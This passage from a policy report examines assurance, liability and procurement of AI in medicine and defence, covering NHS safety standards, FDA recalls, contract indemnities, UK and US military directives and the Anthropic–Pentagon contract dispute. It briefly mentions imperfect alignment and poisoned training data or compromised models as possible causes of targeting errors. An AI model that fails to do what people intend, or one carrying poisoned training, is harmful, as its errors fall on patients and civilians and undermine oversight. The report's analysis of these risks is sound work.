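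The researchers' two trials, partly funded by the accounting firm PwC, found real problems. The company had already abandoned its document-tagging tool. Interviews with four employees revealed that managers had wanted to show they were doing something with AI, that there was little evidence the project was feasible, and that nobody had adequately consulted the intended users. The public agency was still testing its housing tool, and one user wanted concrete information about the tool's effects on people but could not get it.

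These are useful discoveries, but they came from interviews. The researchers did not collect the system's data, performance results or documentation in either trial, so they did not test the part of the method that would catch a developer whose account differed from its records. PIP's auditors also heard a reassuring account from the company, which the purchasing database contradicted. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what people remembered. Some of the six outside experts warned that assessors might reach inconsistent judgements and that errors could be "quite severe" for a high-risk system.

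### Whether liability would make assessors more careful

Assessors often have a commercial reason to be lenient. Clients choose and pay them, and a strict assessor may lose work to a more lenient one, as prosecutors say happened at Brumadinho. Liability to injured people gives the assessor something to lose by passing a bad product. The German court made this argument about incentives, and the evidence from PIP supports it. TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the fraud just by comparing the gel purchased with the number of implants made.

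The objection to holding assessors liable is that those facing large claims will leave the market or certify less. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year to examine a frontier developer, and there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that its carelessness will contribute to a $1 billion loss. If it can be made to pay the whole loss, its expected liability is $2 million a year, twice the fee. It can refuse the work, charge far more, or only check whether certain documents exist. Withdrawal would be a particular problem in Illinois, where developers will need an auditor to comply with the law. Kim and colleagues found that companies already have little incentive to accept outside assurance, and one expert could not imagine any of their past employers submitting to it.

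Brazil offers some evidence for both sides. In April 2019, a few months after the arrests of the TÜV SÜD engineers, the national mining agency stopped operations at more than 50 dams that had no valid stability declaration. Some engineers may have refused to sign merely to protect themselves, but others may have been reporting real danger. The authorities were also tightening the rules, so we can't isolate the effect of the arrests. Refusals prompted by liability can also be useful. If an assessor had refused to certify the dam at Brumadinho and Vale had been unable to find another who would, the company might have had to move the offices and canteen that stood below it.

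The threat that auditors will withdraw is a stronger argument against unlimited liability than against liability itself. If the law capped the auditor's share at $100 million, the auditor's expected liability in the example would fall to $200,000 a year, which it could insure against and include in its fee. Injured people could still claim the rest from the developer. Courts can also limit the duty itself, as the EU court did in *Schmitt*, by requiring an assessor to investigate warning signs but not to guarantee the product. An assessor would then be liable if it had seen the test report on strokes in the cerebellum and ignored it, but might not be if the developer had skilfully hidden the report.

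An assessor that must investigate only when it sees warning signs can benefit from not looking for them, so the law also has to require a minimum level of inspection. After the PIP scandal, the EU required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance unless the state takes on their liability or performs the assessment itself. Insurance makes it more likely that a careless assessor can pay damages, and an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to ask how the assessor works.

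## Assurance and responsibility when hospitals buy AI

A hospital that buys a certified AI tool usually took no part in certifying it, and the hospital's scanners, staff and patients may differ from those the assessor had in mind. England's National Health Service (NHS) therefore asks the manufacturer and each organisation that deploys the product to carry out separate safety assessments. The United States has no equivalent national scheme, so hospitals there depend more on federal clearance of the device and on the terms they can negotiate with the seller.

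### England's paired safety standards

DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. The standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. They also cover health software that is not a medical device. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the UK device regulator, the MHRA, does not regulate some AI tools that only transcribe or summarise consultations for a clinician to review. For those tools, the two standards may be the main safety check.

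The manufacturer goes first. Under DCB0129 it has to:

- appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a clinician with training in digital safety, to oversee the work
- keep a *hazard log*, which lists the ways the product could harm patients, how severe and likely each harm is, and what will reduce the risk
- write a *clinical safety case*, which is an assurance case for the product, and summarise it in a report
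- revisit all of this when the product changes or a customer reports an incident

The hospital then does the same work for its own setting under DCB0160, with its own safety officer, hazard log and safety case. Its assessment covers installation, daily use, updates and removal of the product. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that a manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each hospital needs a new one. They add that the standards give overall accountability to the organisation's "top management". The hospital's leaders own the risk, although the safety officer oversees the assessment.

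The manufacturer gives the hospital its hazard log, safety case report and clinical risk management plan. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, says these documents must be good enough for the hospital to make "an informed risk assessment". The log must show what has happened to each hazard since it was identified.

Suppose the manufacturer's hazard log for a stroke-detection tool includes the risk that the tool will rank a stroke as routine. The listed safeguard is that a radiologist will read every scan within an hour. The manufacturer cannot supply the radiologist, so a hospital with nobody on duty at night has to find another safeguard or switch the tool off in the evening. If the hospital copies the entry into its own log unchanged, both its safety case and the manufacturer's will depend on a safeguard that does not exist.

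In principle, this scheme requires more than a completed process. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts clinical safety cases with compliance-based approaches, which assume a product is safe if its developer followed the technical standards. A safety case must argue that people have understood and dealt with the relevant risks. Somebody has to read that argument critically, but no central body monitors whether hospitals have written their safety cases, and the standards do not define what makes a good one.

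### Where the handover fails

In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. Of these, 178 reported how many digital tools they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. (A product in use at two hospitals counts twice.) Among the deployments for which organisations also reported on assurance, 17.3% had safety cases from both the manufacturer and the deploying organisation, 8.7% had only the manufacturer's, 4.6% had only the deploying organisation's, and 70.1% had neither.

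The survey covered all digital tools, so its figures are not specific to AI. Organisations also disagreed about what to count, with some hospital trusts reporting only three tools and others more than a thousand. Without a safety case, a hospital would struggle to show that anyone had thought about the risks, even if someone had.

Comments accompanying the figures suggest that the handover often fails at purchase. One organisation wrote that the manufacturer's safety case "is not requested as part of the IT procurement process". Suppliers were expected to provide it anyway, but nobody recorded whether they had. Another organisation reviewed older systems only after a serious incident or during further development. A council of safety officers had argued that systems that have run for years without trouble are probably less risky. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for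 a long time. Their examples include an error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator. The error lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people.

Hospitals also have few people to do the work. A follow-up analysis found that NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. Trusts averaged 107 deployments, or about 80 for each full-time officer. Even this overstates the officers' capacity, since most also have other duties. Their training typically takes 9 to 12 hours, yet they may have to tell a senior manager to delay a purchase.

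Still, 13 organisations reported that every tool they used had both safety cases, including one organisation with 50 tools. Many hospitals could presumably do the same if they gave the work more priority.

### What the revision may change

NHS England explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current standards, which means they must take them seriously and need a good reason to depart from them. This is a weaker duty than the legal requirement to comply that Oskrochi and colleagues describe. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law so that information standards can bind health bodies from July 2025 and IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England expects future versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 to use these powers, but the 2018 versions do not.

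The consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026. Before it opened, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted to keep mandatory requirements and identified gaps, including AI governance and the interactions between complex systems. They also wanted clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply.

A stricter duty would help injured patients only indirectly. Oskrochi and colleagues think claimants could already use a missing safety case as evidence that a hospital behaved recklessly. That seems plausible if the hospital never asked the supplier for one. The claimant would still have to show that a proper assessment would probably have prevented the injury, which is difficult if the fault was as hard to find as the one in QRISK2.

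### How weak data becomes the clinician's problem

Even when the paperwork is complete, one party can end up with a duty to deal with another party's uncertainty. Ryan and colleagues traced how this could happen with their diabetes tool, which predicts complications over the next six months.

One chain of events starts with gaps in the training data, which the developer cannot fully correct. The clinician then has to decide whether to believe a prediction of "High" or "Low", and may not know which patients the data left out.

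Another chain starts with the general-purpose software that the developer used to train the model. Its makers may not have designed it for safety-critical work, and the developer may have no access to the source code. A bug in it could remain undetected when the system is used in a consultation. In Ryan and colleagues' first map of responsibilities, nobody had the task of checking this software, so they added that task.

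The tool gives the clinician some help by listing the patient data that most influenced each prediction. For high blood pressure, it might list body mass index first. But the same factors can have a similar influence whether the predicted risk is high or low, and then the list gives the clinician little reason to accept or reject the prediction.

An extract from Ryan and colleagues' analysis lists seven possible problems, and the safeguards for four of them rely on the clinician's expertise. One of the four is a wrong prediction, and another is a correct prediction that the clinician disagrees with. In both cases, the advice is to give priority to clinical expertise. The clinician cannot tell these cases apart during the appointment. Trusting their own judgement prevents harm in the first case but loses the tool's benefit in the second, and they may not find out which it was for six months.

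Ryan and colleagues conclude that the tool may increase the clinician's burden of risk instead of reducing it, and that the extra checks could lengthen consultations. If the developer had failed to process the data properly, they would attribute the model's inadequate training to the developer, but they expect that people would still hold the clinician accountable for the wrong diagnosis.

The paired standards could interrupt the first chain if both parties used them well. The manufacturer could list in its hazard log the patient groups with too little data, and the hospital could decide not to use the tool for them. The hospital would then decide once, with time to examine the evidence, instead of leaving each clinician to decide at every appointment.

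### What FDA clearance tells a hospital

Most AI devices reach American hospitals through 510(k), the process featured in *Lohr*, which compares a new device with an older one, called the *predicate*. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be at least as safe and effective. Any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in the evidence can pass down such a chain.

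Clearance therefore means that the FDA accepted a comparison. It does not require a prospective trial, in which researchers use the device on new patients and track the results. It also does not show that the device will perform as well on a given hospital's patients as it did on the manufacturer's test data.

In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. Manufacturers began 79 of the recalls (43%) within a year of clearance, roughly twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general.

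Lee and colleagues also checked whether each device's FDA summary reported any clinical validation. Among the recalled devices, those with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for devices that the manufacturer had validated on existing data and 2.0 for those it had tested prospectively. After adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the clearance date and the medical specialty, the researchers found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for publicly traded manufacturers. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press such companies to launch early, though large companies may also sell more devices and hear about more faults.

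A device can be recalled without having injured anyone, and validation may have taken place even if a device's summary doesn't report it. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's figures. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), also makes the link between recalls and missing validation look less certain. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which had recalls. Devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of recall, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference in risk.

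The timing of the recalls may be the more useful finding for a buyer, because a hospital that installs a newly cleared device uses it during the period when many faults emerge. The hospital can run the tool alongside its existing process for a few months before relying on the results, and it can ask for validation data on patients like its own. It can also specify in the contract who pays if something still goes wrong.

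### Disclaimers, indemnities and insurance

Software sellers usually write the first draft of the contract. A typical draft includes a *disclaimer* of any promise that the product is accurate or fit for a particular purpose, and a cap on what the seller would owe the customer. Many drafts also state that clinicians are solely responsible for medical decisions. Such terms predate the current wave of AI. In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described in the medical journal *JAMA* how suppliers of electronic health records used "hold harmless" clauses to leave hospitals and clinicians with the consequences of software errors.

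An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and either the hospital or the developer can make one. Suppose a hospital pays $150,000 a year for a stroke tool, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. The tool misses a stroke, and the patient wins $3 million from the hospital. Even if the tool was mostly to blame, the hospital can recover only $150,000 under the contract. The hospital or its insurer must pay the other $2.85 million.

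If the hospital had negotiated an indemnity of up to $5 million for injuries the tool causes when staff use it as instructed, the developer would have to reimburse the full $3 million. A small company may not have that much, so the hospital should also require the developer to carry enough liability insurance, and should check that the policy does not exclude AI.

The developer could still use the words "as instructed" to avoid paying the indemnity. If the instructions tell clinicians to verify every result independently, the developer can argue that anyone who missed the system's error did not follow them. If that argument succeeds, the indemnity will not cover the cases for which the hospital wanted it.

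None of these terms binds the patient, who did not sign the contract and can sue the developer directly. But if the hospital has promised to indemnify the developer, the hospital must cover the cost of that claim. In England, a seller cannot use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but two businesses can generally agree which of them will ultimately pay.

### Why clinicians may be left with the risk

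Clinicians do not sign the contract either, and they seldom have a say in its terms. Like other operators, they are easy to identify after an accident, and the law on careless doctors is more familiar than the law on software. According to Healthcare Brew, the American Medical Association says AI should not operate without oversight by a human professional, which makes it harder for a doctor to argue that the tool caused the error.

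How much a clinician stands to lose depends on the country. American patients often sue doctors by name. Malpractice insurance usually pays, but the payment is recorded in a national database that hospitals check when hiring. In England, NHS trusts normally pay for their employees' negligence through a state-run scheme. An English hospital doctor is therefore more likely to face an investigation by an employer or professional regulator than a bill for damages.

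British organisations disagree about who should be liable. When the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare asked for evidence, some respondents said the professional who uses the system should be liable, others the provider that deploys it, and others the manufacturer, according to Patient Safety Learning. In September, the commission (2026) recommended that contracts between manufacturers and health care providers set out the risk controls and regulatory commitments of both. HTN reports that the commission wanted to avoid front-line staff being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

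For the stroke tool, such a contract might require the developer to report any fall in accuracy and the hospital to have a radiologist available at night. After an accident, investigators could see which party had broken its promise. The contract would still need an indemnity or a similar term to settle who pays.

Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims, welcomed the commission's warning that clinicians could become a liability sink. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that the organisation was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendations for updating product liability law. Medical Protection has a financial interest in moving liability towards developers, but its point is still fair, because a better contract between a hospital and a developer doesn't make a patient's claim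 against the developer easier to prove.

### Rules for US civilian agencies

Federal agencies have to do more when they buy AI than private American hospitals do. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. They treat AI as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. M-25-21 presumes that AI for diagnosing patients is high-impact. The rules do not cover national security systems.

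The Department of Veterans Affairs is a civilian agency that runs a large hospital system. Before it uses a high-impact stroke tool, it must test the tool under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the project must review. Whoever accepts the risk must sign for it. The department must then monitor the tool, train the staff who use it and make sure people can intervene. If it cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the tool unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. Under M-25-22, agencies must write contracts that allow this testing and monitoring.

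These duties resemble those of DCB0160, because the organisation that deploys the tool must assess its own use of it. They go further by requiring the risk owner's signature, but they can be waived, so they are less strict than they appear. The memoranda do not cover who compensates an injured patient. Under a separate law, a veteran who alleges malpractice by the department's staff sues the government, and the clinician is personally immune. If a doctor in a veterans' hospital and a doctor in a private one made the same mistake with the same tool, only the private doctor could be sued for it.

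## How armed forces build assurance and responsibility into procurement

The White House rules for civilian agencies exempt national security systems, so the Pentagon works under its own rules, as do other armed forces. A defence ministry may do most of the assurance work alone, because it writes the requirements, judges the evidence, accepts the residual risk and uses the product, whereas in medicine a manufacturer, a regulator and a hospital share that work. The ministry also has to expect an enemy to try to make the system fail.

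Many governments have signed broad principles for the responsible military use of AI. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that states can use procurement to turn those principles into specifications, tests and duties for suppliers.

### A purchase in six phases

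Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military purchase into six phases. They do not say who does the work in each phase, and practice differs between countries. The table shows one plausible way to assign the work, drawn largely from British rules, for an invented purchase of software that picks out armoured vehicles in drone video.

| Phase | Who specifies | Who proves | Who accepts | What goes on record |
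|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operational requirements | Commanders and planners describe the task | Planners show that AI suits it better than other methods | Senior officials, if the risk is major or higher | Reasons for choosing AI; first ethical risk assessment |
| 2. Technical requirements | Requirements managers set the operating domain and acceptable performance | Engineers show that the requirements cover the known hazards | The official in charge of the project | Requirements; hazard analysis |
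| 3. Suppliers and tenders | The ministry lists the evidence it wants | Bidders show that they are competent | The ministry's project team | Invitation to tender; bids |
| 4. Evaluation, negotiation and selection | Negotiators draft the contract | Testers independent of the supplier check its claims | An approver whose rank depends on the residual risk | Test reports; risk rating; approval |
| 5. Contract and delivery | The contract fixes what the supplier must deliver | The supplier shows that the delivered version complies | The command that will use the software, which takes on the risk | Acceptance tests; known weaknesses; handover |
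| 6. Review | The command decides what to monitor | Users and the supplier show that performance is holding up | The risk owner, who can withdraw the software | Monitoring data; tests of each update |

Missing technical requirements are hard to add later, because the supplier will already have designed its product without them. The contract then determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which risks. If it covers the software but not the test data, the ministry may be unable to obtain that data after an accident.

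The sequence suits ships and aircraft better than software, where the phases often overlap. An army might field a first version of the vehicle-spotting tool, collect video from operations and receive a retrained model three months later. Somebody has to accept the risk of the new model too. Goussac and Boulanin warn that fast cycles can fragment accountability unless the buyer has settled who decides at each step.

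### Named officers and approval by residual risk

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence directive that asks projects to make up for lost traceability with other evidence, also sets out who answers for AI within the ministry. Each major division must appoint a *Responsible AI Senior Officer*, who ensures that people with defined responsibilities carry out suitable assurance of the division's AI projects. Anyone running a medium- or high-risk project must inform this officer. Each year, the division's board sends a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. Goussac and Boulanin report that every command has nominated an officer.

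When a system passes from the team that developed it to a command that will use it, the directive requires the outgoing officer to check that the new organisation has proper accountability mechanisms. The incoming officer must understand and accept the risk of using the system. NHS hospitals have a similar duty to assess what they receive, but some never asked for the manufacturer's safety case.

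The seniority of the person who approves a use of AI depends on its ethical risk rating, which combines likelihood and impact:

- **Critical or severe:** the second permanent under-secretary or, exceptionally, ministers
- **Major:** a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments
- **Moderate or minor:** the division itself, which can delegate the decision

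The rating measures residual risk, assuming the safeguards are in place "and working as intended". This makes sense if the safeguards are sound, but if the project team is too optimistic about them, the project may not reach senior officials. Suppose the vehicle-spotting software sometimes labels a bus as an armoured vehicle. The team rates the risk as severe, then lowers it to moderate because an analyst will check every label. If busy analysts trust the software as readily as drivers trusted the automated car on Victor and colleagues' test track, the safeguard is much weaker than the team assumed. The directive gives special attention to AI that applies physical force and to novel or contentious uses, but even for these, its wording appears to make referral to the ministry's central AI unit depend on the level of risk.

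JSP 936 also addresses the tendency to blame operators, stating that an AI system's behaviour is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder" (a senior person who answers for the safety of an activity). Those who govern the project must identify who is responsible for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the training data. For every agreed use, they must also state where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable, and review this if the use changes. An inquiry into the mislabelled bus could then ask for the name of whoever approved the training data. The rule does not settle how to divide the blame, and naming someone is fair only if that person had the authority and information to do the job.

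These duties are less strict than the word "must" implies. The directive's cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will. A project can also depart from a requirement if it assesses and manages the extra risk. The ministry left the framework for rating ethical risks and the detailed duties of the senior officers to a second part, which it intended to write during 2024. When it issued version 1.1 in November 2024, it had only preliminary guidance, available internally. It committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

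### The evidence a supplier must provide

JSP 936 requires the same confidence in AI from an outside supplier as in AI that the ministry develops itself. Project teams must require suppliers to show that they have the people, processes and experience for the intended use. A supplier that has built on open-source or commercial software must argue convincingly that this has not undermined confidence in the result. JSP 936 also requires a record of where all the training and test data came from, including data that the ministry supplied.

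For a civilian robot or vehicle, the ministry must also identify the "military delta", the differences between the conditions it was designed for and those in which soldiers will use it. A delivery drone's record over a quiet suburb is little evidence of how it will fly when its navigation signals are jammed. If the supplier's evidence is insufficient, the project team may have to set up its own tests.

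The directive recommends, but does not require, that contracts cover who owns the data and algorithms and who has access to them over the system's life. This seems too weak for a system that will need retraining. A ministry with no right to the data depends on the original supplier to fix faults and explain them.

A ministry can also misjudge how strong its evidence is. JSP 936 uses the term *assurance risk* for the risk that comes from the assurance process itself, typically because requirements are imprecise, nobody can trace them through the model, or the system behaves unpredictably. For example, two suppliers might each report that their software mislabels 1% of vehicles, but one tested it on thousands of clips that an independent team had chosen to match the operating domain, while the other used 200 clips of its own choosing. The second supplier's figure carries far more assurance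 risk.

If this risk is too high, the ministry must not adopt AI for that purpose. If it is tolerable, the assurance work must be proportionate to the harm that wrong outputs could cause. The directive sets no numerical limit, so the risk owner has to judge what is tolerable and may later have to defend that judgement.

JSP 936 also lets a project team argue that an AI system is no riskier than the person or technology it replaces. That comparison needs to include how often people will use the system. An analyst who checks 100 vehicles a day and mislabels 2% of them makes two mistakes a day, while software that checks 10,000 a day and mislabels 1% makes 100.

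### Ethics without enough law

In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) of the University of Exeter argue that JSP 936 neglects the most important rules in war, the law of armed conflict. They count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in its section on legal and ethical considerations, and find it inexplicable that its passages on assurance do not mention legal aspects. The law of armed conflict binds the armed forces whatever their ethical principles say, so they cannot use a system in armed conflict if it fails to comply, however well it meets other criteria.

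The criticism of the assurance section is accurate, because a team that followed only that section could assemble a complete record without asking whether a commander could lawfully rely on the software. Other parts of the directive tell projects to seek legal advice from the start and require an analysis that can support a legal review by setting out how people and AI share the work.

Sari and Evans point out that almost nothing in international law obliges a company to design products that armed forces can use lawfully, and that the relevant rules concern how people use a weapon. The Geneva Conventions bind states, not businesses. In Britain, it is a crime to help someone commit a grave breach of the conventions, and the government refuses export licences if there is a clear risk that a product will be used for serious violations.

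When the ministry commissioned most of its equipment, it could write the law into its requirements. Many AI companies now develop a product with private investment before looking for a military customer. Suppose a start-up spends £20 million on software that recommends targets but cannot show a commander the images behind each recommendation. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and the ministry's lawyers may conclude that a commander relying on this software could not meet this duty. The ministry would then have to pay for a redesign, risk breaking the law by using the software, or go without it.

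Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out what the law requires of AI systems, publish detailed expectations and talk to companies early. That will be difficult because, as they explain, the law is deliberately open-ended and depends on the circumstances of each attack, so engineers cannot turn "everything feasible" into a number. The ministry could still specify features that make compliance possible, such as a display of the source images, their age and the software's confidence in each label.

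### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state's own lawyers normally carry out this review, and the state need not publish it. The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol and the United States is not, though Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

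The rule has gaps. It does not forbid a state from developing or owning a weapon it could not lawfully use, according to Sari and Evans, and it does not cover work a company does independently of government. Goussac and Boulanin add that the protocol defines neither "new" nor "weapon, means or method of warfare". Software that nominates targets may or may not qualify, and nobody has settled whether a retrained model is new. In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review existing weapons again after modifying them, but the drafters were not thinking of products that change every few weeks.

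A review can also become outdated even if the software stays the same. Suppose the vehicle-spotting tool detects 95% of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. On open ground where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are armoured, it correctly flags 475 and wrongly flags 5, so about 1% of its alerts are wrong. In a town where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are armoured, it correctly flags about 10 and wrongly flags another 10, so about half of its alerts are wrong. A lawyer who approved heavy reliance on the tool for the open ground would have no basis for approving it in the town.

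Goussac and Boulanin suggest that contracts should provide for repeated assessment as a system changes, and require suppliers to share the documents that lawyers need. No legal department could fully review every weekly update, so the contract would have to specify which changes call for a new review. Sensible candidates include a new type of target, a different region, less human supervision or a marked rise in errors. JSP 936 already requires projects to monitor the system's performance and surroundings during use, and to test both old and new behaviour after each update. Lawyers could use the same data to spot changes that call for a new review.

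### The Pentagon's directive and the push for speed

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, sets the American rules for autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Weapons must go through rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before entry into service, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for urgent military need.

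The directive covers weapons, so a separate tool that only recommends targets to a person would usually fall outside it, even if the person accepts nearly every recommendation. The directive is policy rather than statute, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress but must notify the congressional defence committees.

On 9 January 2026, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum directing the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. In it, he calls for the Pentagon to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also directs officials to remove obstacles in areas including testing and certification, and to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, where a model does not fully do what people intend.

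The memorandum did not repeal Directive 3000.09. Goussac and Boulanin could not tell from public documents how the department would fit thorough legal, safety and ethical reviews into the shorter timetable. An official who must field a model within 30 days and also test it realistically may be unable to do both, and will need to know which instruction a superior will enforce.

### Gaps in the Software Acquisition Pathway

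Most custom military software in the US goes through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a procedure from 2020 that replaces one long development with frequent releases. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the pathway gives officials enough guidance to buy AI. They invented two examples, an AI system that combines sensor data to recommend targets and conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the pathway's planning phase and looked for the instructions an official would need in five areas. They rated the guidance explicit if it gave a direct instruction, partial if relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and absent if there was none.

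| Area | Guidance for the targeting AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The detail is in supplementary guidance that an official could miss |
| Data | Partial | No minimum standards for recording origins, labelling or versions |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking a release to its data, model and settings |
| Monitoring and updates | Partial | No set triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
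| Human oversight | Partial | No required plan, and no review that checks for one |

The same guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. Lugo and Davis conclude that the pathway is workable but leaves each programme office to work out too much that is specific to AI. The missing link between a release and its data would matter most after an accident. If the targeting system picked the wrong building, investigators might be unable to tell whether a hacked program, poisoned training data or a compromised model caused the error. An office might also treat a retrained model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs.

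The study is limited because one person, the author with experience of defence procurement, did all the rating, and both programmes are hypothetical. It also assesses the documents' instructions to officials, not what officials do, and a capable office might fill every gap in those instructions itself.

The study's rating for monitoring and updates may even be too generous, because it relies partly on the White House memorandum M-25-22, which almost certainly would not cover a targeting system. Without the memorandum, officials would have less guidance on testing a system after purchase or rolling back a bad update.

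Lugo and Davis propose a separate AI branch of the pathway. Each programme would have to document its training data, define what triggers retraining or renewed approval, and keep a record linking each release to its data and model.

### Faster buying and independent testing

Slow procurement also harms people. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from concept to first delivery, but Goussac and Boulanin note that an advantage in AI can vanish within months as the enemy adapts. Ukraine needed drones that could finish an attack after Russian jamming had cut them off from their pilots. Its state-run marketplace now lets military units choose directly from more than 1,000 products. Those products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but Ukraine has published little about how that review works.

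Britain now aims to deliver digital programmes within three years by fielding a basic version early and improving it. The US Replicator programme set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Waiting for better evidence is not necessarily safer, because a commander who refuses an imperfect drone may have to send soldiers instead.

Speed makes independent testing more important, because a ministry that buys quickly has less time to discover that a supplier was wrong. Suppliers know their products best but have an interest in the sale. Goussac and Boulanin argue that a buyer that demands assurances it cannot check has not verified anything. The buyer needs its own experts or outside evaluators it can trust. In November 2025 Britain began a pilot of an "AI Model Arena", where the defence ministry can compare models against its own benchmarks. By contrast,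 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by about half that year.

How long testing takes depends on what it has to show. If test conditions match real use and failures are independent, about 300 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 100 uses. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A team with cheap drones might fly 300 trials in a week or two, which is a small delay even for an army at war. Testing a much stricter claim could take longer than the technology stays useful, and a ministry would then have to choose between fielding the system sooner and gathering more evidence.

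Buyers can reduce the conflict by testing the most dangerous functions first and fielding the rest in stages. An army could use the vehicle-spotting tool for surveillance while testers work out whether it is reliable enough to help choose targets. Koopman's objection to staged assurance still applies, and here the early risk also falls on civilians, who did not agree to it. The case for independent testing is strongest when a mistake would harm outsiders.

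### Contract terms and control: the Anthropic dispute

A contract can also determine what the buyer may do with a system that works. Anthropic's terms barred national security customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts, which would remove such limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term on 24 February, and the company refused two days later. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

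The case for the Pentagon's clause is that an elected government, acting within the law, should decide how its forces fight. A commander cannot plan around software whose supplier may forbid an operation. The case for a supplier's limits is that the company may know of weaknesses the buyer has not found. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Terms of use are still a poor substitute for public law, because a company can change them and a buyer can look for another supplier.

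On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a risk. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority applied a 2018 procurement security law and agreed there was a risk that the department or its contractors would keep building Claude into the department's information systems. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

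Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he did not give the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The September ruling stands until the court acts on the request, which was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

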